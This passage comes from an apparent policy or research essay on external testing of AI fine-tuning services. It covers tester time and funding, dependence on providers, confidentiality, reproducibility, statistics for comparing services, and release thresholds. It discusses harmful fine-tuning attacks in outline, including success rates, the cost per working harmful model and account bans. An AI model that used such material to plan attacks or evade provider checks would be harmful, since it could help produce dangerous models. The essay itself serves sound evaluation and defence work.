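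Testers also have less time and money than some attackers. The 45-job test plan described earlier would cost a few thousand dollars, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions in its worst-case study. Charnock and colleagues report that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they report, had about a week. They argue that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious flaws, because they lack the time to design new methods or repeat failed tests.

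This matters more for fine-tuning, because every attempt requires a training run. The 45 jobs could take more than a week if run in sequence, so a tester might spend the whole period on attacks prepared in advance and have no time to learn from the failures.

Giving testers more time would help, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a long test can delay a release and that the model may change before the public gets it. A fine-tuning service that is already running has no release to delay, so its provider could give testers access all year. If that is impossible, the provider can explain its checks to testers at the start. This partly makes up for a short test, because an attacker might need months to work out the same information.

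### Dependence on the provider

Outside testers may need access, money or permission to publish from the company they are testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which control the terms. Testers who need the provider's approval for their next project have a reason to soften their current findings, even if nobody asks them to.

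Confidentiality rules can also remove evidence from an external review. OpenAI had METR delete a comparison of drafts from its review of OpenAI's worst-case test because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The comparison concerned the thresholds for dangerous capability, and readers can't see how the drafts differed or judge whether the difference mattered.

The tester and provider should agree on what can be published before the test, when the provider doesn't yet know whether the results will embarrass it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a company, recommends that the contract cover access, the handling of information, conflicts of interest and legal protection. It also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records can undermine the credibility of their work. For a fine-tuning test, the contract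 should let the tester publish the number of attempts and successes without approval, and limit the provider's review to details that would help an attacker. An unfunded tester with an ordinary account can then check part of the work by repeating it.

### Results that others cannot repeat

A responsible tester withholds the training files, triggers and test prompts that make an attack work, so readers can't check whether the files were as harmful as the tester says or whether the test prompts were fair. The tester can give a second team controlled access to this material and let that team publish its own result. Before the test, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but it lets the second team confirm that it has the original files.

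Much of what published results leave out would be safe to publish. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models and found only one measurement that gave both the exact number of harmful results and the exact number of trials, two figures that would not help an attacker.

A test cannot be repeated once the model is gone, even with complete records. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, along with their tuned versions, for shutdown on October 23, 2026. After that, nobody can repeat the 2023 attacks on OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI is also withdrawing fine-tuning, which will soon rule out new attacks on GPT-4.1. Charnock and colleagues recommend lasting access to the same model for independent replication. A provider could offer this by keeping retired models available to approved researchers. Without such access, testers should save every answer so that others can at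 least check the grading.

### When a test is useful without proving safety

Murphy and colleagues point out that a provider has to stop every kind of attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects to the general form of this idea because it divides all systems into secure and insecure. Every large system has some vulnerability, so that standard makes them all insecure and doesn't distinguish a careful provider from a careless one. Testing is still useful because it can help to make attacks harder, compare services and catch regressions, meaning defences that used to work and no longer do.

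An external test raises attackers' costs only if the provider acts on the findings. Suppose a fix lowers an attack's success rate from 58% of jobs to 10%. At $50 per job, the average cost of a working harmful model rises from $86 to $500, which would not stop a serious criminal. If the provider also closes the account after every failed attempt, the attacker loses an average of nine accounts before succeeding, which could be a real obstacle if accounts are hard to get. None of this helps if the attacker can download an equally capable open-weight model.

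To compare two services, a tester must submit the same attacks to both, at about the same time and with harmless controls, but the attacks need not be a random sample of all attacks. If ten of 20 attack jobs succeed on one service and three of 20 on the other, luck is an unlikely explanation, since two equally strong services would differ by at least that much only about 4% of the time. A result of ten against seven would be almost no evidence of a difference. Even a clear difference applies only to the attacks tested, and the service that did better might do worse against others.

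Small differences between models that rarely give harmful answers are much harder to detect. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harmful-answer rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 330 prompts, a ranking of two such models would be mostly noise.

External testing is most useful for detecting regressions, because the tester compares the service with its own past results. If a provider used to block a particular file every time and now lets it through, something has got worse, even if that file is unrepresentative. This works as long as the tester repeats the test under the same conditions and the provider doesn't adjust its defences to the test files.

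These benefits don't justify a decision that depends on attacks almost never succeeding. Suppose a provider thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If a safe model has a harm rate of 0.5% and an unsafe one 1%, Kaur calculates that the provider would need 915 prompts without a harmful answer before releasing the model. If the rates are 0.005% and 0.01%, it would need about 92,000. If a single success could help someone build a biological weapon, the provider would do better to use worst-case fine-tuning to find out whether the model could give that help at all.
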